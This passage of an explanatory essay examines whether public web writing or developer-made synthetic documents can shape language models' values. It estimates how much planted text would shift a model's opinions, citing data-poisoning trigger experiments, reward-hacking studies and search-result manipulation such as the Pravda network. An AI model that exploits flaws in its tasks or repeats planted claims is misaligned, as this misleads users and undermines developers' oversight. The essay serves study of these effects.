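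Text spread throughout pretraining, as web writing is by default, may therefore shape a model's values more durably. But the comments had other advantages, especially their point of view. In tests on the smaller models, third-person comments and neutral summaries did little better than no comments on questions about the intended values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh likewise found that documents describing AI assistants as compassionate worked better than documents about animal welfare that never mentioned AI. Most writing about kindness is about people, so the model has to infer that the lesson applies to an assistant.

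The consistency of the training data also matters. In every answer in Anthropic's datasets, the AI resists temptation or gives advice in line with the constitution, while any position on the web has opponents.

Even a consistent set of documents can fail when it contradicts what a model has already learned. In *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the added documents described reward hacking as acceptable, and the models trained on them spoke favourably of it. But when reinforcement learning taught the models to exploit flaws in their tasks, they still became broadly misaligned, as if they had learned that cheating goes with bad character. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents steer a model well when they add new associations but unpredictably when they are meant to override old ones. They didn't trace where the old association came from, but if it came from the web, a large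 body of public writing can limit what a developer's documents achieve later.

Developers can also repeat a lesson as often as they like. Brazilek and Tidmarsh deliberately reused phrases such as "sentient beings" across 40 subject areas. Deduplication removes copies from public web data, and nobody ensures that the remaining pages make the same point.

The last advantage is that developers can test a dataset, find out what went wrong and rewrite it. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes this process for Gemini 3 Flash. In one early dataset, the assistant asked for clarification when a question was vague. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even about "What is 1+1?". The team built a tool that uses a language model to find patterns that recur too often in a dataset. In the synthetic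 documents, the tool found many stories in which a character criticises Gemini and then realises that Gemini was right. The researchers suspected that this pattern made the training signal unclear, and told the model that wrote the documents to avoid it.

Their experience also shows that control over the text doesn't guarantee success. Example conversations improved the model on all four of their alignment tests. Midtraining on Reddit threads, blog posts and research papers about Gemini's good traits helped on most of the tests, but only after many weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's abilities. Early versions could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Specialists with direct access to the model struggled to make descriptions change its behaviour, and a web author would have to do so without feedback.

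### How public writing can reach the later stages

The boundary between curated and public text isn't fixed, because developers take much of their curated text from the web. They can select pages for midtraining unchanged, so the author's own words benefit from appearing late in training and being repeated. They can also use a page as raw material for new text. Minder and colleagues inserted comments into 51 million ordinary web documents. A classifier had rated half of the text, by token count, as harmful. The values being taught came from the comments rather than the pages they responded to.

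Developers can generate a lot of text from a short passage of public writing. One of Tice and colleagues' test questions, about designing a successor, was inspired by a passage in one of their sources, the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, in which an AI works out how to make its successor loyal to itself. At the average of about 2,800 aligned documents per question and 740 tokens per document, those few sentences led to about two million tokens of generated text.

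A writer who describes a dilemma clearly may influence which situations a developer's data covers, but the developer decides how the AI behaves in them. For example, *AI 2027* was a warning, yet in the aligned documents the AI does what its developers want.

Developers can more easily build training data from a text when they have permission to reuse it. Anthropic released Claude's constitution under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose, and Cho and colleagues built their midtraining data on it. The constitution is a special case, since a leading developer wrote it to shape its own model. But any essay that explains how an assistant should reason through hard cases could serve as a source in the same way, if a developer chose it.

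Outsiders can also publish finished training data. Brazilek and Tidmarsh put their animal-welfare documents online, and Tice and colleagues released the documents that OpenAI later used in its experiment. People who publish such datasets intend them for training, unlike nearly everyone else who writes on the web.

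## What one writer, or many, could expect to change

A few people publish ordinary essays partly for future models. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen makes the best-known case for it in *You Should Write More Online*. He argues that people who stop publishing erase their facts, values and preferences from the models that will matter later. He considers this urgent because today's corpora may shape the models that generate tomorrow's training data. Gwern would pay to have his website included, and he puts heavily documented code online so that models become more useful to him.

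The economist Tyler Cowen relayed this argument in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Gwern, why should you write?*, then made his own case in a January 2025 column, *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*. He suggests writing to teach models, persuade them, convince them that the writer is important, and leave a record they could later use to imitate the writer. Scott Alexander is mostly doubtful in Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*. The software engineer Sean Goedecke is also mostly doubtful in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, except about spreading ideas.

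Their arguments concern several outcomes that need very different amounts of text. A model might correctly describe who a writer is, imitate the writer on request, repeat the writer's ideas or share the writer's values, but only the last is clearly a change of disposition.

### Knowing and imitating a writer

The easiest change for a writer to achieve is getting models to know who they are. A distinctive name appears in little other text, much like the trigger phrases in the experiments with 250 documents. Gwern reports that models can identify his anonymous comments, and that a mentor character called "Gwern" often appears when a conversation turns to language models. A writer known as Janus traces the character to Gwern's early essays on GPT-3. Gwern has a devoted following, so this anecdote is weak evidence about an average blogger. Being known can also hurt a writer, and Gwern cites the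 journalist Kevin Roose's published conversation with Microsoft's chatbot Sydney as an example of careless writing.

Imitating a particular writer's style is harder. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) prompted models with writing samples from more than 400 everyday authors and a summary of what to write, and found that the results still matched personal style poorly. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that each model has its own style, distinct from those of other models and human authors. Imitating a little-known author from training alone, without samples in the prompt, should be harder still.

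Cowen expects imitations to improve, and advises writers to publish on many subjects and record their feelings as well as their opinions. Alexander finds imitations of his style unpleasant, and points out that many people share similar styles and opinions. Even a perfect imitation would not be a disposition in the sense used here, because a model that can write like Cowen on request may show no trace of his influence to other users.

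### Repeating a writer's ideas

An idea can reach a model through people who discuss it, even if the original page never enters the corpus. Goedecke's example is "glue work", a term Tanya Reilly popularised for the under-rewarded coordination that holds engineering teams together. When he raised the subject with GPT-5, it immediately used the term. Far more people know the phrase than have read or heard the original talk. They explain it in their own words, so deduplication doesn't remove their explanations, and a new term also has few competing terms.

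Cowen argues that even slight persuasion is worth the effort, because people increasingly ask models questions instead of using search engines. GPT has referred Alexander to his own blog posts, and he would be glad if it sent a thousand other people there. But he expects this to last only a few years, until models can review the evidence equally well without him.

Cowen also suggests being nice to AI systems in case they favour writers who treat them as important, though he calls this conjecture. Goedecke compares it to being nice to Google in the hope of a higher ranking, and neither writer offers a test of the idea.

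### Sharing a writer's values

Alexander considers whether a good argument for atheism would make future models more likely to be atheists. He expects developers to train models to be neutral on religion, whatever the web contains. If they didn't, a model that averaged the opinions in its corpus would barely be affected by one essay among thousands of years of writing on the subject, and a model that could think the question through itself wouldn't need the essay. Alexander can't see what sort of model between these two would be influenced by a well-written essay.

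His point about developers agrees with the experiments on opinions that post-training covers. Religion is close to the hardest example he could have chosen, and the rest of his argument is weaker for subjects with little text, where one essay can noticeably affect the average.

He also doubts that writers should want this influence. A model would already need basic values such as fairness to consult people about anything else, and he is uneasy about imposing his more personal tastes on later generations.

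The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* raises the question of whether early influence grows or fades as models improve. Persuasive ideas might gain strength with each round of training, or more capable models might rely less on what people wrote. Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher, told the magazine that the latter would leave a "rather uninspiring amount of influence". One experiment described earlier gives Gwern's argument some support, since small models picked up political leanings from a larger model's answers to unrelated questions. But the experiment showed only one such transfer, and Gwern's argument requires a leaning to survive many.

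### An estimate for one writer

A writer who publishes a 2,000-word essay every week for ten years produces about a million words, or roughly 1.3 million tokens. That is one part in 11.5 million of a corpus the size of FineWeb, which has 15 trillion tokens.

The lowest dose in Graf and colleagues' company experiment was 0.001% of tokens. In a 15-trillion-token corpus, that would be 150 million tokens, or the work of 115 such writers if every sentence stated the same preference. But if the effect depends on the number of planted tokens rather than their share of the corpus, one such writer could supply all 520,000 tokens planted for the largest model.

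Changing how a model acts as an AI system took far more text. The 5 billion generated tokens that Tice and colleagues added during pretraining equal five million posts of 1,000 tokens, or the output of about 3,800 people writing a million words each. The 500 million tokens they added at a late stage equal half a million posts, or the output of about 385 such people, but only a developer can place text at that stage. Tice and colleagues list as an open question whether the effect depends on the number of tokens or their share of the corpus. If it depends on the share, matching the pretraining amount in a 15-trillion-token corpus would take 150 billion tokens, or 150 million posts.

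### Which assumption matters most

The balance-of-opinion model gives a rough way to compare the assumptions. Suppose that N documents in a corpus take a side on a question, that a fraction b of them are favourable, and that a group of writers wants to raise this to b′. If each essay has a chance p of reaching the training data and then appears r times, the group must publish

essays = N × (b′ − b) ÷ [(1 − b′) × p × r].

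If 10,000 existing documents are evenly split and a group wants to raise its side's share to 55%, it needs about 3,300 essays. This estimate assumes that a third of the essays reach the training data, which is about the rate for distinct pages that had already passed Dolma 3's rules. It also assumes that each essay appears once and that post-training leaves the shift intact. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

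| Assumption | Range | Essays needed for a five-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the training data | 100% to 10% | 1,100 to 11,000 |
| Times each essay appears | 7 to 1 | 480 to 3,300 |
| Part of the shift left after post-training | 100% to 14% | 3,300 to 75,000 |
| Existing documents that take a side | 100 to 10 million | 33 to 3.3 million |

The amount of existing text matters most by far. Ten million documents, about 0.3% of the web pages in Dolma 3, seems a reasonable guess for a broad moral question. Which side the existing text takes matters less. If only 10% of the 10,000 existing documents were favourable, a five-point rise would take about 1,800 essays.

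Post-training comes second, and it can make the goal unreachable. The 14% in the table is roughly the share of the shift from the highest dose that remained after post-training in Graf and colleagues' largest model. If less than a tenth remained, even a corpus whose documents all agreed would produce a final change of less than five points.

The smallest figure in the table, 33 essays, is too low, because only 11 of them would reach the corpus and models in the trigger experiments failed to learn even a crude rule from 100 documents. Several hundred essays is a safer minimum. Posting reader comments is much less efficient than publishing essays. Graf and colleagues estimate that getting 250 comments into a corpus would take between 100,000 and a million attempts on randomly chosen pages.

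Suppose one person devotes the whole million words to a single question, as 1,000 essays, and a third of them reach the corpus. An evenly split question would move by 38 points if 100 other documents addressed it, by 1.6 points if 10,000 did, and by 0.002 points if ten million did. With ten million other documents, moving the question by five points would take 330,000 people writing ten essays each, assuming the other side wrote no more than before.

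These figures apply to a stated opinion. A disposition such as trust in people depends on many documents that never address the subject directly, so there is more competing text and it is harder to count.

### Where a small group could matter

The estimate is higher for people who write early about something new, when few other documents exist and nobody has settled on terms for it. It is also higher for writers in small languages, where less text competes with theirs.

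A text can have a larger effect when other people act on it. Tice and colleagues credit essays by Alex Turner, nostalgebraist, Janus and Joe Carlsmith with prompting their research and influencing its design, and write that the paper would not exist without those essays. The team then generated about 11 billion tokens of text and trained models on it. The essays probably changed models more by persuading a few researchers than they could have as pages in a training corpus.

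Developers and researchers can also choose a text directly. Aaron Silverbook's project Hyperstition AI generated 5,000 novels with AI, and Silverbook reported that some people at AI labs were experimenting with them. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, he describes a $5,000 grant as covering a small part of the cost of generating about a billion tokens, twice Tice and colleagues' late-stage dose. A small group can therefore produce enough text. Tice and colleagues also used stories from the project in some of their midtraining experiments, though with weak results. In his second progress report, *Special Persona Training*, Silverbook tentatively found fiction less effective than dense, repetitive statements about how good the characters were.

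Well-known writers may get a chance to suggest training material in conversation. Alexander once spoke to someone with strong connections at major AI companies who planned to train a model on great works of literature and ethics. He argued against the idea for half an hour. The person still invited him to recommend a book, but he couldn't choose one.

None of these routes helps much with a question like whether lying is ever justified. The literature on it is immense, developers already train models on the subject, and another essay is unlikely to introduce an idea that others will copy. The American Scholar compares writing for AI to voting, which people do without expecting to decide the election. The comparison is fair for the collective effect of many writers, but it gives an individual author no reason to expect a visible effect.

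### Pages that an assistant finds by search

An assistant can also repeat a page that was never in its training data. Many assistants search the web to answer a question and add what they find to the prompt, which doesn't change the model's parameters.

To test how easily one person could change AI answers, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain invented a ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. He published it on his personal website, which gets little traffic. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating it as fact, he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. No developer trains a new model on a page and releases it that quickly, so the answers must have come from search.

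The effect depended on what else was online. A journalist at Business Insider published a rival ranking but failed to displace Germain. Germain suspects his claim had more support because his BBC article and several blogs had repeated it, even though the BBC article said it was false. The effect was also easy to undo. Gizmodo soon found that Google's answer no longer named any champion, and that ChatGPT's answer seemed to have changed too.

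Larger campaigns have had less success. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots on false claims from Pravda, a Kremlin-linked network of websites. The company NewsGuard had earlier found chatbots repeating the network's claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov and colleagues put 13 prompts to several copies of each chatbot in Britain and Switzerland. Of 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site, usually while disputing the claim or calling it unverified. Nearly all the links came from Microsoft's Copilot, in response to narrow questions that reputable sources hadn't covered.

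The researchers conclude that gaps in reliable information explain the links better than deliberate manipulation of models. Their evidence doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because planted text would also work best where little else has been written. And since the chatbots could search the web, the test can't show whether training on Pravda's pages had any effect. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same models the same questions with search turned off.

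Search is the faster way to inform people about a narrow subject, and one page may be enough. But a retrieved page affects only the answers for which an assistant retrieves it, so it can't give a model a lasting tendency across other subjects. It's hard to tell from a single conversation whether a model is drawing on training or search. When GPT sends Alexander to one of his own posts, it may have learned about the post in training or just found it through search. Goedecke's advice to publish outside a paywall, on pages that load without scripts, suits both routes.
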